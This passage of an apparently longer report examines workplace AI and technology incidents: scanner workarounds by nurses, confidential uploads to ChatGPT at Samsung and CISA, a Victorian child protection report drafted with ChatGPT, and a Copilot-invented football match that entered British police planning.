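The most successful fix, though on a small scale, came from watching nurses and then changing the room. *Improving Medication Safety in an ICU* (Fair, Burns and Lindsley, 2023) describes a team at Johns Hopkins Hospital that saw three nurses give medicines before scanning them and three others scan where they couldn't see the computer's alerts. The team put tables for the medicines in front of the computers, standardised the workflow and trained the staff. The scanning rate it observed rose from 73 to 100 percent, and the unit went 17 months without a reported error caused partly by a failure to scan. Nurses may scan more carefully when a colleague is watching, and some errors go unreported, so the true improvement could be smaller.

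Telling nurses how often they scanned had a limited effect on the five wards studied in *Raising the barcode* (Grailey, Brazier and Franklin, 2024). The scanning rate rose from 15 to 38 percent in the first six weeks, then levelled off far below the researchers' eventual target of 95 percent.

Scanning can decline without continued effort. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* covers 613,868 doses on five wards of a London hospital trust during the system's first 16 months. Scanning declined on four wards and fell to around 5 percent on the busiest. On the fifth, a senior nurse ran a campaign that recognised the nurses who were best at scanning and gave nurses a chance to raise problems with the equipment. The share of medicines scanned there rose from under 20 percent to over 55 percent.

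The London logs also show that recorded reasons may be unreliable. Over time, staff most often selected "barcode unreadable" as their reason for not scanning a medicine, and this was the first option on the menu. A hospital that relied on the log might buy better labels when the real problem was a shortage of scanners or time.

Spare barcodes are still in use 18 years after Koppel and colleagues described them. ECRI's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026) reports answers from 93 respondents, nearly all in the United States. Only 53 percent said their hospital had fully adopted measures against scanning substitute barcodes, and one obstacle respondents mentioned was that nurses can find images of barcodes online. Across all the safety practices in the survey, respondents most often credited progress to monitoring, particularly direct observation,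 and to changes that made the correct action easier.

### A scanner and a chatbot

Like the housing clerk, the nurses had more work than the official procedure allowed for, and they found a quicker method that usually caused no visible trouble. Some nurses stopped reading labels because they trusted the scanner to catch any mistake, much as the clerk trusted the chatbot's ranking. In both settings, someone nearby could have seen what was happening long before it appeared in any record.

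The parallel with AI tools is weaker when it comes to purpose. Koppel and colleagues define a workaround partly as a departure from what a system's designers intended, and the scanner's designers intended it to check a patient and a medicine against an order. A hospital can write the procedure down in seven steps, and an observer with the list can recognise a departure. The Dutch observers did this by comparing their notes with the ward's procedures after each medication round.

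A general chatbot has no such list. Its maker never planned for a clerk to rank tenants' letters, but sells it for almost any task involving text, so the ranking does not contradict the maker's intentions. The ranking counts as unplanned in the clerk's office because the council approved the chatbot only for drafting. If the council had approved it for "office work", an observer would have had no standard to judge her behaviour against.

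The consequences also differ. A nurse who bypasses the scanner removes a protection and exposes the patient to familiar errors such as the wrong drug or dose. The clerk used the chatbot to replace her own reading of the letters, not to switch off a safeguard, and the possible errors depend on the task she gave it. If she had asked it to calculate rent arrears instead, the dangers would have been different.

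A scanner vendor could therefore learn a good deal about other wards by spending a month on one, since nurses everywhere use the device for the same job. An AI lab would learn much less about how a bank or a police force uses the same chatbot from a month in the housing office. Hazard analysis is still possible for one job at a time. The council could work with its clerks to map a letter's route from the postbag to the repair crew, and ask at each step what someone in a hurry might hand over to the chatbot. The lab does not know the route, so it would need the council's help to do the same.

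## Confidential files pasted into ChatGPT at Samsung and at CISA

The nurses were bypassing a safety check, but in two widely reported cases, at Samsung Electronics in 2023 and at the US civilian cyber defence agency in 2025, employees had permission to use ChatGPT. The problem was what they entered into it, a danger both organisations had worried about beforehand.

### Three leaks in Samsung's chip division

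Samsung at first blocked ChatGPT at work because it feared leaks. On 11 March 2023, its semiconductor division lifted the block so that staff could get to know the technology, while its phone and appliance division kept the block. Less than three weeks later, Jeong (2023) reported in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* that the company had identified three leaks in the semiconductor division.

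When a program for downloading data from a database of equipment measurements produced an error, one employee pasted all of the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for tracking defective equipment and yield (the share of chips that come out usable) and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone and transcribed it with an app from Naver, a Korean internet company. This employee then asked ChatGPT to turn the transcript into minutes, so the meeting's contents passed through two outside companies' software.

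These are ordinary tasks for a chatbot, and Samsung allowed staff to use the tool. It had told them to be careful about information security and not to enter private information, but the wording that Jeong quotes does not mention source code. An engineer might well have focused on repairing the code without considering whether it was secret.

Jeong does not explain how Samsung found out. The company may have been monitoring its network, or the employees or their colleagues may have reported the leaks. A Samsung official declined to confirm anything, calling it an internal matter.

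Samsung started an investigation that could lead to disciplinary action and limited each question to 1,024 bytes, roughly 170 English words or, in the usual encoding, 340 Korean syllables. The limit would have made pasting a long program tedious, but a password or a yield figure would still fit easily. The company also warned that it might block ChatGPT after another leak.

A wider ban followed at the start of May. According to a memo seen by Bloomberg News and described by The Japan Times (2023), Samsung was concerned that services such as ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing stored data on outside servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. In an internal survey in April, 65 percent of respondents had called such tools a security risk. Samsung threatened violators with punishment up to dismissal, according to Fortune (2023), and later told staff that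 the ban was temporary.

Samsung confirmed that the ban applied to its mobile and appliances division (Channels TV, 2023), but the leaks Jeong described were in the chip division. The memo also dated a source code leak to April, after Jeong's article had appeared. There may have been another leak, or the memo may have given the date of the news coverage.

Samsung has since reversed its policy. For some years it steered staff towards Gauss, an AI system it built, but in June 2026 it allowed its phone and appliance division to use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*. Staff still use Gauss because it connects to the company's internal systems. Kim (2026), in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*, reports that Samsung chose the three products after a pilot with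 about 2,500 employees.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that the change extended to all of Samsung's employees in Korea, including the chip engineers. They get ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organisations, and Codex, an AI agent that OpenAI advertises for writing, reviewing and debugging code. An engineer with a broken program could now be encouraged to use these tools to fix it, which is very similar to what led to an investigation in 2023.

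### An exception for the head of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had been adjusting its rules on chatbots for two years before the incident. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) reports that the department began letting staff use commercial tools in 2023, but only with publicly available information. It also announces an internal chatbot called DHSChat.

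In May 2025, DHS abruptly cut off the commercial tools. Two unnamed sources in Reuters' *Musk's DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns* said it suspected workers of using them improperly with sensitive data. The following month, Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, told members of the Coast Guard, another part of DHS, to stop using commercial chatbots for work and cancel any subscriptions. They could use DHSChat instead, including for documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive but unclassified material.

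Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director that same May. Soon after arriving, he asked the staff of the agency's chief information officer for special permission to use ChatGPT, which DHS was blocking for other employees. That summer he uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version, according to four DHS officials interviewed by Sakellariadis (2026), who broke the story in Politico that January. None of the files was classified. The uploads set off several automated warnings designed to stop government material from leaving federal networks.

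CISA and the officials disagree about when this happened. The agency said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. But one of Politico's sources described several alerts in the first week of August alone, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, told MeriTalk reporter Hansen that Gottumukkala had permission "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited".

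Both accounts could be right if the sensors flagged July uploads late, or if McCarthy meant only that the last *authorised* use was in July, in which case an August upload would have been shadow AI. Otherwise one side has the dates wrong. The alert logs would probably settle the question, but neither side has published them.

Senior DHS officials reviewed what Gottumukkala had uploaded and whether it had done any damage. He also met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss how to handle such files properly. When sensitive material is exposed, DHS policy requires an investigation and then a decision on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. TechRepublic could not establish what the review concluded.

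Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on 5 February 2026 and asked for answers by 19 February (Grassley, 2026). He asked why Gottumukkala had sought access to ChatGPT, what limits applied to it, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files. He also requested copies of every uploaded document and an unredacted copy of the review.

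One week after that deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that the department praised his work and did not give ChatGPT as a reason. The move is poor evidence that he was penalized for the uploads, since he had other troubles. Cybersecurity Dive lists a failed polygraph test and a long effort to remove the agency's chief information officer, which succeeded hours before Gottumukkala himself left.

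In June, Grassley (2026) wrote to the new acting director about a contractor who had left CISA passwords in a public code repository. He referred to his February inquiry but did not mention receiving a reply.

### Where pasted text goes

When someone pastes text into a chatbot, the browser or app sends it to the provider's servers, where the model processes it with the rest of the conversation and generates a reply. This does not alter the model, but the provider normally stores the conversation, partly so that the user can return to it. A copy of the employer's text is then on a computer that the employer does not control.

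A provider may later use stored conversations to train future models, a separate process that adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts such text better. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially passages that occur many times. A program that one engineer pasted once is therefore unlikely to appear in a stranger's chat, although the engineer's employer cannot rule it out. The provider can delete a stored conversation fairly easily, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

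In 2023, OpenAI said that it trained its models on users' prompts and warned against entering anything confidential, according to another Fortune article (2023). Jeong reported that OpenAI's employees also checked what users entered. In January 2026, TechRepublic said that OpenAI receives whatever people upload to the public version of ChatGPT and may use it to improve responses for others. Consumer chatbots commonly let users opt out of training, but an employer cannot see whether its staff have done so on their private accounts.

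Contracts for business accounts, by contrast, typically exclude the customer's data from training unless the customer agrees, and administrators can often set how long the provider keeps conversations. When OpenAI announced the Samsung deal, it mentioned data protection, access management and security controls, but gave no retention period. Such terms vary by provider and plan, so an employer has to check its own contract. DHSChat is stricter still, because DHS configured it to keep employees' inputs inside federal networks.

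The Samsung deal also shows that sending code to an outside company is not always a leak. Samsung's engineers can now send text to OpenAI under terms the two companies have agreed on. In March 2023 they sent it under the terms of the public service, and Samsung told its staff that it could not get the data back.

### Harm without a further leak

No report on either case shows that a competitor or a foreign government obtained the files, so it is unclear whether the uploads did any harm.

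As soon as a confidential file leaves its owner's control, the owner can no longer decide who reads it or when to delete it, and depends on the provider to prevent theft and to resist or comply with legal demands. In many countries, a company keeps legal protection for a trade secret only while it takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If Samsung had tolerated employees pasting confidential files into ChatGPT, a rival accused of copying its methods could have used that against Samsung in court.

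An unclassified government document can still be useful to an adversary. DHS's *Handling and Disseminating Sensitive But Unclassified Information* (2022) covers information that could indicate the government's intentions, capabilities or operations. For instance, a contract to buy a particular security product might reveal which weakness an agency is trying to fix. Contracting documents can also contain suppliers' prices, which the agency has no right to disclose. The loss can also fall on someone who had no say in the disclosure, as when a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, entered a child's personal details into ChatGPT.

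Investigating also takes time. At DHS, the acting general counsel and the chief information officer both helped assess the possible damage. They had to do this whether or not anyone at OpenAI ever opened the files. These burdens are much smaller than the harm to Samsung would have been if a rival chipmaker had obtained its code. Much of the alarm in both cases was about the possibility of that kind of harm.

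### What each organisation had foreseen

Confidential files from both Samsung and CISA reached the public version of ChatGPT, though each organization had some safeguards. Samsung had given its staff a vague instruction, and it identified three leaks within three weeks by means it did not disclose. CISA had a default block, a procedure for exceptions and working sensors. The sensors gave officials something to investigate, but they do not seem to have stopped the uploads.

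The risk was anticipated in both cases, in the sense that a planner could have chosen safeguards from the description "staff may paste confidential files into a public chatbot". Samsung had blocked ChatGPT to prevent this, and Amazon had warned its employees about it in January 2023. DHS had cut off commercial tools only weeks before Gottumukkala received his exception, apparently because it suspected staff of doing the same thing.

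DHS may have given less thought to who would receive an exception. When the head of an agency requests one, the people handling the request work for that person and may find it hard to refuse or to attach strict conditions. One official told Politico, "He forced CISA's hand into making them give him ChatGPT". The accusation is anonymous and comes from inside an agency with bitter internal disputes, and McCarthy described an authorised exception that other employees had too. Still, the Melbourne survey's results for high earners give employers reason to watch exceptions for senior staff at least as closely as those for other staff.

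The Samsung case is better described as a failure to act on a foreseen risk. OpenAI's guidance told users not to enter sensitive information, and Samsung gave its engineers a similar warning. Both companies relied on the engineers to remember it while they were trying to get a program to run. In March 2023, Samsung had limited means to do the employer's share of preventing leaks. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise until that August, so a company that wanted its staff to use ChatGPT itself had to let them use the public version. CISA had more choice in 2025, because its parent department already ran a chatbot that it had cleared for documents like the ones Gottumukkala uploaded.

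## A child protection report drafted with ChatGPT in Victoria

At Samsung and CISA, the risk came from what employees typed into ChatGPT. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker also copied text out of it, and that text went to a court deciding where a young child should live. The fullest public account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, published in September 2024 by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator. OVIC studied policies, web logs, emails and extracts from court reports, and met senior employees. It lists no interview with the worker, who had resigned, so the worker's account comes from an interview the employer conducted.

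### The report and the hearing

The worker was employed by Child Protection, a service within Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing. When its staff believe a child is not safe at home, they can apply to the Children's Court for an order. They support the application with a report on what has happened, the family's strengths, the risks to the child and what the worker recommends.

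The child's parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, though not against the child. Within days of hearing about the charges, Child Protection staff investigated, concluded that the child was at unacceptable risk and went to the court. The court made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. Around September 2023, as the case moved towards a final order, the worker drafted the supporting report with ChatGPT. A team manager reviewed the report and signed it off before it went to the court.

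About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read the report. The lawyer found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate, suspected that ChatGPT had been used, and alerted Child Protection. The worker admitted using ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report, submitted a replacement, told the people affected, and notified OVIC in December.

The investigation does not explain why the manager approved a report that made a lawyer suspicious. One possible reason is that the lawyer was new to the report. But the department later had concerns about how thoroughly the whole unit assessed risk, so the unit's checks may have been weak before anyone there used ChatGPT.

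### A sign of risk listed as a strength

One part of the report recorded that the father had used one of the child's toys for sexual purposes. A later part presented the same toy as a strength, citing the "age-appropriate toys" the parents had provided as evidence of how well they supported the child's development. OVIC considered this so inappropriate that a human practitioner could not reasonably have written it.

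The mistake was about what the toy meant. ChatGPT did not invent the toy, as it would have in a typical hallucination, and anyone checking the report against the case notes would have found a toy in both. Only the worker knows what they typed, but they described using ChatGPT to turn dot points into full paragraphs. A model filling a section on family strengths from a list of notes might well pick out a toy, especially if the worker left out why it mattered.

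OVIC blamed the way language models work, saying they predict likely words without understanding context. It acknowledged that later models might handle context better. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but even a much better one cannot take account of a fact the worker never gave it.

The council in the invented housing case approved its chatbot only for drafting, not for making decisions. In a child protection report the two are hard to separate, because turning a list of facts into paragraphs involves deciding what each fact shows. A worker who intends to make every judgement personally could still adopt judgements implied by ChatGPT's wording.

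The department told investigators that the wording understated the harm to the child and could have led Child Protection to do too little. The errors did not change any decision by Child Protection or the court, perhaps partly because the child was already out of the parents' care under the interim orders and the lawyer caught the problem quickly.

The mother, the father and the child's carer variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they learned that their information had been disclosed to OpenAI, although there was no sign that it had been shared any further.

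### How the practice spread through the team

The worker reported using ChatGPT regularly for about a month, to save time and make the work look more professional. Besides the report the lawyer noticed, the worker had used it for case notes, letters to clients and two other court reports.

Colleagues gave a longer period, telling the department that the team had known about the practice for three or four months, possibly more. The worker had shown others how to do it, typing in clients' names during the demonstration. None of the colleagues admitted to using ChatGPT themselves. Everyone interviewed had some reason to be careful, so neither the worker's figure of one month nor the colleagues' denials are firm evidence of how far the practice had spread.

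If the colleagues were counting back from September, the practice began in about May or June 2023. In May, the department held three sessions for managers and leaders that mentioned the privacy and security risks of generative AI in general terms, and it expected those attending to discuss the risks with their teams. Around the same time, one team may have been learning the technique from a colleague, much as two clerks in the housing office copied the first.

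A demonstration like this is persuasive because the paragraphs appear at once and describe a case that everyone in the room recognises. An error in them may not be noticed for weeks, if at all. The team also fits Rogers's description of users who change a tool when they have little contact with anyone who knows it well. As far as the investigation shows, nobody raised the practice with the department before the lawyer did.

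OVIC did not examine caseloads, so it is unclear whether the worker was under the kind of pressure that made Dutch nurses more likely to bypass their scanners, or just disliked writing reports.

### The review of 796 cases

Senior Child Protection staff reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months to find any closed case that needed further action because of ChatGPT or poor practice. In 100 of the 796 cases, they found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT to write court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments.

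The signs of ChatGPT use included American spelling, nonsensical references and language that was more elaborate or flattering than Child Protection's plain house style. One document described a carer's "unwavering dedication" to a child's wellbeing. Another described an untidy home with "trash cans" and a "musty odor", along with pizza boxes, stained carpets and mildew. A reader cannot tell from the document whether the worker saw all of those things or typed only that the house was dirty and ChatGPT supplied the rest. In the second case, the problem is more than overwriting, because the document contains invented evidence against a parent.

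The reviewers also had trouble telling who had written what. The unit's risk assessments already had weaknesses, and an odd or shallow passage could have come from a chatbot or from a struggling employee. The reviewers sometimes disagreed. The figure of 100 could therefore be too high or too low. Some of those cases may contain no AI text, while a worker who asked ChatGPT for short sentences and Australian spelling would have left few of the signs the reviewers were looking for.

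The department found that none of the other documents could have distorted the risk assessment as seriously as the original report. OVIC agreed after reading nine examples the department supplied, but nine examples give limited reassurance about all 100 cases. OVIC also concluded from those examples that staff had probably used ChatGPT for more than the one report and had probably entered personal information.

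### What the department could see

The department then checked its web logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 of its roughly 7,000 employees, almost 13 percent, had opened the ChatGPT website on a work device. The count includes people who looked once out of curiosity, but not those who used only a private phone.

The department's logs recorded only that a browser had visited the ChatGPT site. Staff used their own accounts, where they could see their past prompts and the replies, but the department had no technical means of checking what they had typed. Sensors at CISA did raise alarms about material leaving the network, so OVIC goes too far when it presents the department's limit as one that applies to organisations generally.

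Investigators therefore had to infer what the worker had entered. The worker claimed to have removed names and identifying details and to have checked the results. OVIC found this untrue on the balance of probabilities. Names appeared frequently in the passages that looked machine-written, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and then put them back. Someone that careful would probably have noticed what the report said about the toy. Colleagues' memories of the demonstration also counted against the worker's account. The argument is circumstantial but convincing. Even without names, the remaining details could have identified the family.

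In April 2024, the department's chief information officer emailed the nearly 900 employees to remind them of the rules and ask for examples of "constructive and safe use" of AI. Ten replied, mentioning uses such as translation, explanations, study and an Outlook macro. The others may have ignored the email, or they may have been wary of describing their AI use to an employer that had just identified them from its logs.

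Other public bodies in Victoria had a similar difficulty. OVIC's *Question on notice*, its 2026 answers to a parliamentary committee, describes an inquiry OVIC sent to government departments and the police in February 2024. Their joint reply indicated that they generally knew about their planned AI projects but much less about what individual employees were doing. In security plans filed that year, 48 percent of public bodies reported that they were not using generative AI, though many of them probably had no way of knowing.

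### Why the general policies failed

Victorian privacy law requires public bodies to take "reasonable steps" to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The department argued that it already had controls, including its policy on acceptable use of technology, online courses on privacy, security and human rights, a code of conduct, its values and the May sessions for managers. It also noted that the worker had broken several provisions of the technology policy.

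OVIC replied that employees could not be expected to work out from general material whether they could use a new kind of tool, or how to use it safely. The department had no specific rules on generative AI and did not restrict access to it. Its sessions on the subject had reached only managers and leaders, whereas Samsung's warning, though vague, went to the engineers who were using ChatGPT. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached both duties, because it should have been aware of the risks by then.

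The department issued specific guidance to all staff on 25 October 2023, about a month after the worker drafted the report. It instructed staff to keep client and case information out of public AI tools and not to use the tools for child protection queries, which would have covered this case almost exactly. OVIC thought the content broadly sound, but objected that also asking employees to weigh the benefits and risks themselves weakened the prohibitions. The guidance also contained no worked examples of good or bad use.

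The training that followed was mostly about outside attackers, although the department's known incident involved an employee trying to finish a report. About 550 people attended a lunchtime talk on AI and phishing in October, and 500 attended one in March 2024 on AI "from a hacker's perspective". The second talk also included the new rules and an example of someone entering personal information.

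By the time OVIC made its decision, the department was also monitoring its logs and sending automatic reminders to people who opened AI tools. OVIC did not think this was enough for child protection. A reminder cannot ensure that someone reads and follows the guidance, and the department still could not check what people did after receiving one.

### What the department disputed

Peta McCannon, the department's secretary, accepted both breaches in a letter of 18 September 2024 and agreed that the department should have done more. But she called the case "an isolated incident" and wrote that the use of generative AI was "not prolific". She also argued that nobody could say for certain that the worker had entered personal information, and that the investigation had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC replied in the published report that it had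 found such use.

McCannon was right that the evidence about personal information was not certain. Her point about sensitive work is harder to accept, because she acknowledges in her letter that a practitioner used ChatGPT in developing a report for court. The incident was isolated only in the sense that investigators had confirmed one seriously misleading document. The worker had admitted using ChatGPT for other court reports, and the department's reviewers had flagged 100 cases.

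### The order and its expiry

Rachel Dixon, the deputy commissioner responsible for privacy, issued a compliance notice on 3 September 2024. Failing to comply with such a notice is a criminal offence. Its restrictions applied to Child Protection staff, while the department's other employees could continue to use AI tools under the department's guidance.

| What the department had to do | When |
|---|---|
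| Direct Child Protection staff not to use ChatGPT or similar external AI text tools for official duties | By 24 September 2024, after a one-week extension |
| Block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly | From 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
| Scan regularly for similar new tools so that it could block them | From 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
| Prevent Child Protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot | From 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026 |
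| Notify OVIC as it put each of these measures in place, and explain how | On completing each one |
| Report to OVIC on how well the measures were working | 3 March and 3 September in both 2025 and 2026 |

The list of blocked tools did not cover AI features inside common search engines. The block also could not reach private phones, where the order relied on employees obeying the direction.

The order also covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which made it stricter than a ban on public chatbots. An approved business tool, which Samsung eventually chose, could have kept the family's details under a contract with the supplier, but it could still have made the same mistake about the toy. McCannon accepted in the letter that even a secure, approved tool threatens accuracy if people don't check its output properly. The department could ask for any of the technical restrictions to be lifted early, but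 it would need strong evidence that it had better controls.

Georgie Crozier, an opposition politician, asked in October 2024 whether the department had complied and whether it had identified every document drafted with AI. The minister for children, Lizzie Blandthorn, replied that the department had told her it was implementing the requirements, according to the Parliament of Victoria's transcript, *Child protection* (2024). She did not guarantee that the department had found every document, and the reviewers' difficulties with the 796 cases suggest that no one could have.

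Neither the department nor the regulator appears to have published any of the four monitoring reports, the last of which was due in September 2026. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) covers the period when the first report was due, but only restates the findings and the order. The public record therefore does not show whether the blocks worked, whether employees moved to their phones or whether the quality of court reports improved.

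Investigations as detailed as this one may also become rarer. At a hearing recorded in the Integrity and Oversight Committee's *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25* (2026), the information commissioner, Sean Morrison, said that a full investigation can take six months or a year. His office now makes more use of preliminary inquiries, in which an agency can admit a problem and fix it without a formal notice. This may well fix problems sooner, but other employers could learn less from these inquiries.

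The technical restrictions expired on 5 November 2026, and there is no public sign of a successor order. The notice set no end date for the direction to staff, so the direction may still be in force unless the department has withdrawn it. The legal duties to protect personal information and keep it accurate still apply. According to the law firm Maddocks, the regulator's general advice is that public bodies should not use generative AI for decisions or assessments that may affect individuals. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) replaces the regulator's October 2023 statement on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it is guidance for public bodies in general, and in 2024 the regulator had judged that guidance alone could not manage the risks in child protection.

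## A football match invented by Copilot in a British police report

On 5 September 2025, a false claim that the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv had played West Ham United in 2023 entered West Midlands Police's planning for a football match in Birmingham, England. The claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. The force was advising on whether to let Maccabi's supporters into the Birmingham game, and the claim was still in its papers seven weeks later. In the Victorian case, a lawyer noticed the misleading report about a week after it went to the court. The chief constable of West Midlands Police later told Parliament twice that the error had not come from AI.

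The dates do not support the claim in some coverage, such as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, that the error was the reason for the ban on those supporters.

### From the first search to the ban

Maccabi were due to play Aston Villa on 6 November 2025 in the Europa League, a European club competition. Birmingham City Council, which issues the ground's safety certificate, takes advice from a safety advisory group where the police, the council and others discuss an event's risks. For an operation like this, a British police force appoints a gold commander to set the strategy, a silver commander to turn it into a plan, and bronze commanders to run parts of the operation, such as intelligence.

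The fullest public accounts are the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) and a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate. The letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), draws on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. The earliest dates come from a letter that Craig Guildford, then chief constable, sent to the Committee on 15 January (Guildford, 2026).

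| Date in 2025 | What happened | False material |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research Maccabi's last match in the UK, then emailed the result to the silver commander | The invented match |
| 17 September | The manager briefed the first gold meeting | The invented match |
| 1 October | An officer spoke to Dutch police by video about Maccabi's visit to Amsterdam in November 2024 | Unclear, because nobody recorded the call and accounts differ |
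| 7 October | The silver commander briefed the advisory group | Nothing material, in Cooke's view |
| 10 October | The gold commander wrote to the group's chair | Claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | Officers briefed the group again, and it decided against admitting away fans | None of the errors in the letter |
| 24 October | The group reconsidered the matter, using a police paper dated 23 October | The invented match and further claims about Amsterdam |

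In the October paper, the police wrote that the match was a Europa Conference League game played on 9 November 2023. West Ham did play at home that evening, but against the Greek club Olympiacos in the Europa League. Anyone who looked up West Ham's results would have found the mistake within a minute.

It is harder to tell which claims about Amsterdam came from AI. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of them originated in a Copilot query, but it did not say which. In the letter of 10 October, the gold commander wrote that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 officers, that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. The force's records attribute the figure of 2,000 to the Dutch police, so that claim may have come from them instead. Cooke, writing five weeks before the Committee published its report, traced only the invented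 match to Copilot. The case that AI contributed to the letter therefore depends on the Committee's description of the confidential evidence.

### What the AI errors could have caused

The invented match cannot have persuaded the advisory group to exclude the fans, because the group made its decision on 16 October and did not receive the paper until the following week.

The invented match is also unlikely to have changed the minds of the police. It was already in the silver commander's plan in September, when the force still expected to admit away supporters. The force changed its position after the video call with the Dutch police on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports. The Home Affairs Committee describes the assessment of events in Amsterdam as the "tipping point". The sentence about West Ham that Cooke quotes does not mention any disorder, so it gave no reason in itself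 to keep anyone out.

The claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more, because they directly concerned the tipping point and the group's chair received some of them six days before the decision. Officers did not repeat them on 16 October, but Cooke assumes that both commanders still had them in mind when they decided on their recommendation. That assumption is reasonable, though nobody can test it.

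The commanders also had sound reasons to worry. They expected large protests, and they had held intelligence since early September that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves before the match. Legia Warsaw supporters had caused serious disorder in the area in 2023. The force could conceivably have recommended the same ban with an accurate account of Amsterdam, but it would have had to argue more openly that the visiting fans were themselves in danger.

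On 24 October, the group did have the paper containing the invented match. The chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the paper could have helped to keep the ban in place. But Maccabi Tel Aviv had already announced that it would decline any tickets for its fans, so the group had little left to decide.

The invented match had its clearest effects later, when the force gave Parliament false information about its source. The Committee found serious damage to trust in the police, particularly among Birmingham's Jewish residents. Much of that damage had other causes, including the force's failure to consult the local Jewish community before recommending the ban.

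### How the match stayed in the papers

On 5 September, the silver commander read about West Ham in an email from a colleague who managed intelligence. Neither Guildford nor the Committee establishes whether the email mentioned Copilot. Once the match was in the silver plan, later readers would have seen it in a police document and had even less reason to ask where it came from.

Computing reports that Guildford told MPs an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled". If so, the empty search may have been an early warning that the match had never taken place, since police records would probably include a high-risk match played in London only two years before.

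The force had a procedure for checking such material, but Cooke found that some of the information in the October paper had bypassed its intelligence structure. The bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the paper. This commander might have caught the error, although the invented match had come from an intelligence manager.

The police's evidence got worse after the advisory group asked them to improve it. On 9 October, after someone had challenged the proposal to exclude away fans, the chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander sent the letter with the false claims the next day. After the ban drew public criticism, the chair asked for a written report with robust information, and the police produced a longer document with more errors. The officers had already made their recommendation and were looking for material to support it,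 so asking them for reasons did not improve the decision as it often does.

The Home Affairs Committee criticises the group for failing to test claims about events on the public record. Cooke puts more of the responsibility on the police, who sent more representatives than usual, and more senior ones, and pressed their case so hard that members had "little or no option" but to accept it. Cooke's view seems fairer to the members. The Committee concedes that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive, although any member could have looked up a football result.

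Cooke's main explanation is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. He lists eight inaccuracies in the October paper. Apart from the invented match, all of them made the disorder in Amsterdam look larger or the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. If the officers had only been careless, some of their mistakes would probably have favoured the fans. The police wrote that fans had thrown innocent people into the river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The police also wrote of serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, but the official Dutch reports contain one report of an assault on a driver.

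At least one of these errors seems to have been made without AI. The police wrote in the paper that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers over several days. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match in Paris, so someone appears to have attached a real number to the wrong city. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". Copilot made it easier to add a false fact that looked complete, with an opponent, a competition and a date, but the officers were already willing to accept unchecked material. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced any of them.

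The problem came to light after someone leaked the paper and, in November, The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about its contents. They did not recognise parts of it. By then the errors had spread, because the force had used the paper to write its messages for the media, one officer told Cooke's inspectors. On 21 November, the force told the Committee in a letter that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. Cooke found evidence that fans had targeted individual Muslims, but not residential communities.

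### Two wrong answers to Parliament

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He put it down to "social media scraping" and denied that it had come from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he returned with a note and told them that the force had worked out what happened. He said that an officer had used Google, and added, "We do not use AI".

Guildford says he learned three days later that the intelligence manager had used Copilot. He wrote to correct his evidence on 12 January. The Spectator Australia quotes him as saying that people had told him it was a Google search, and that his belief was "honestly held".

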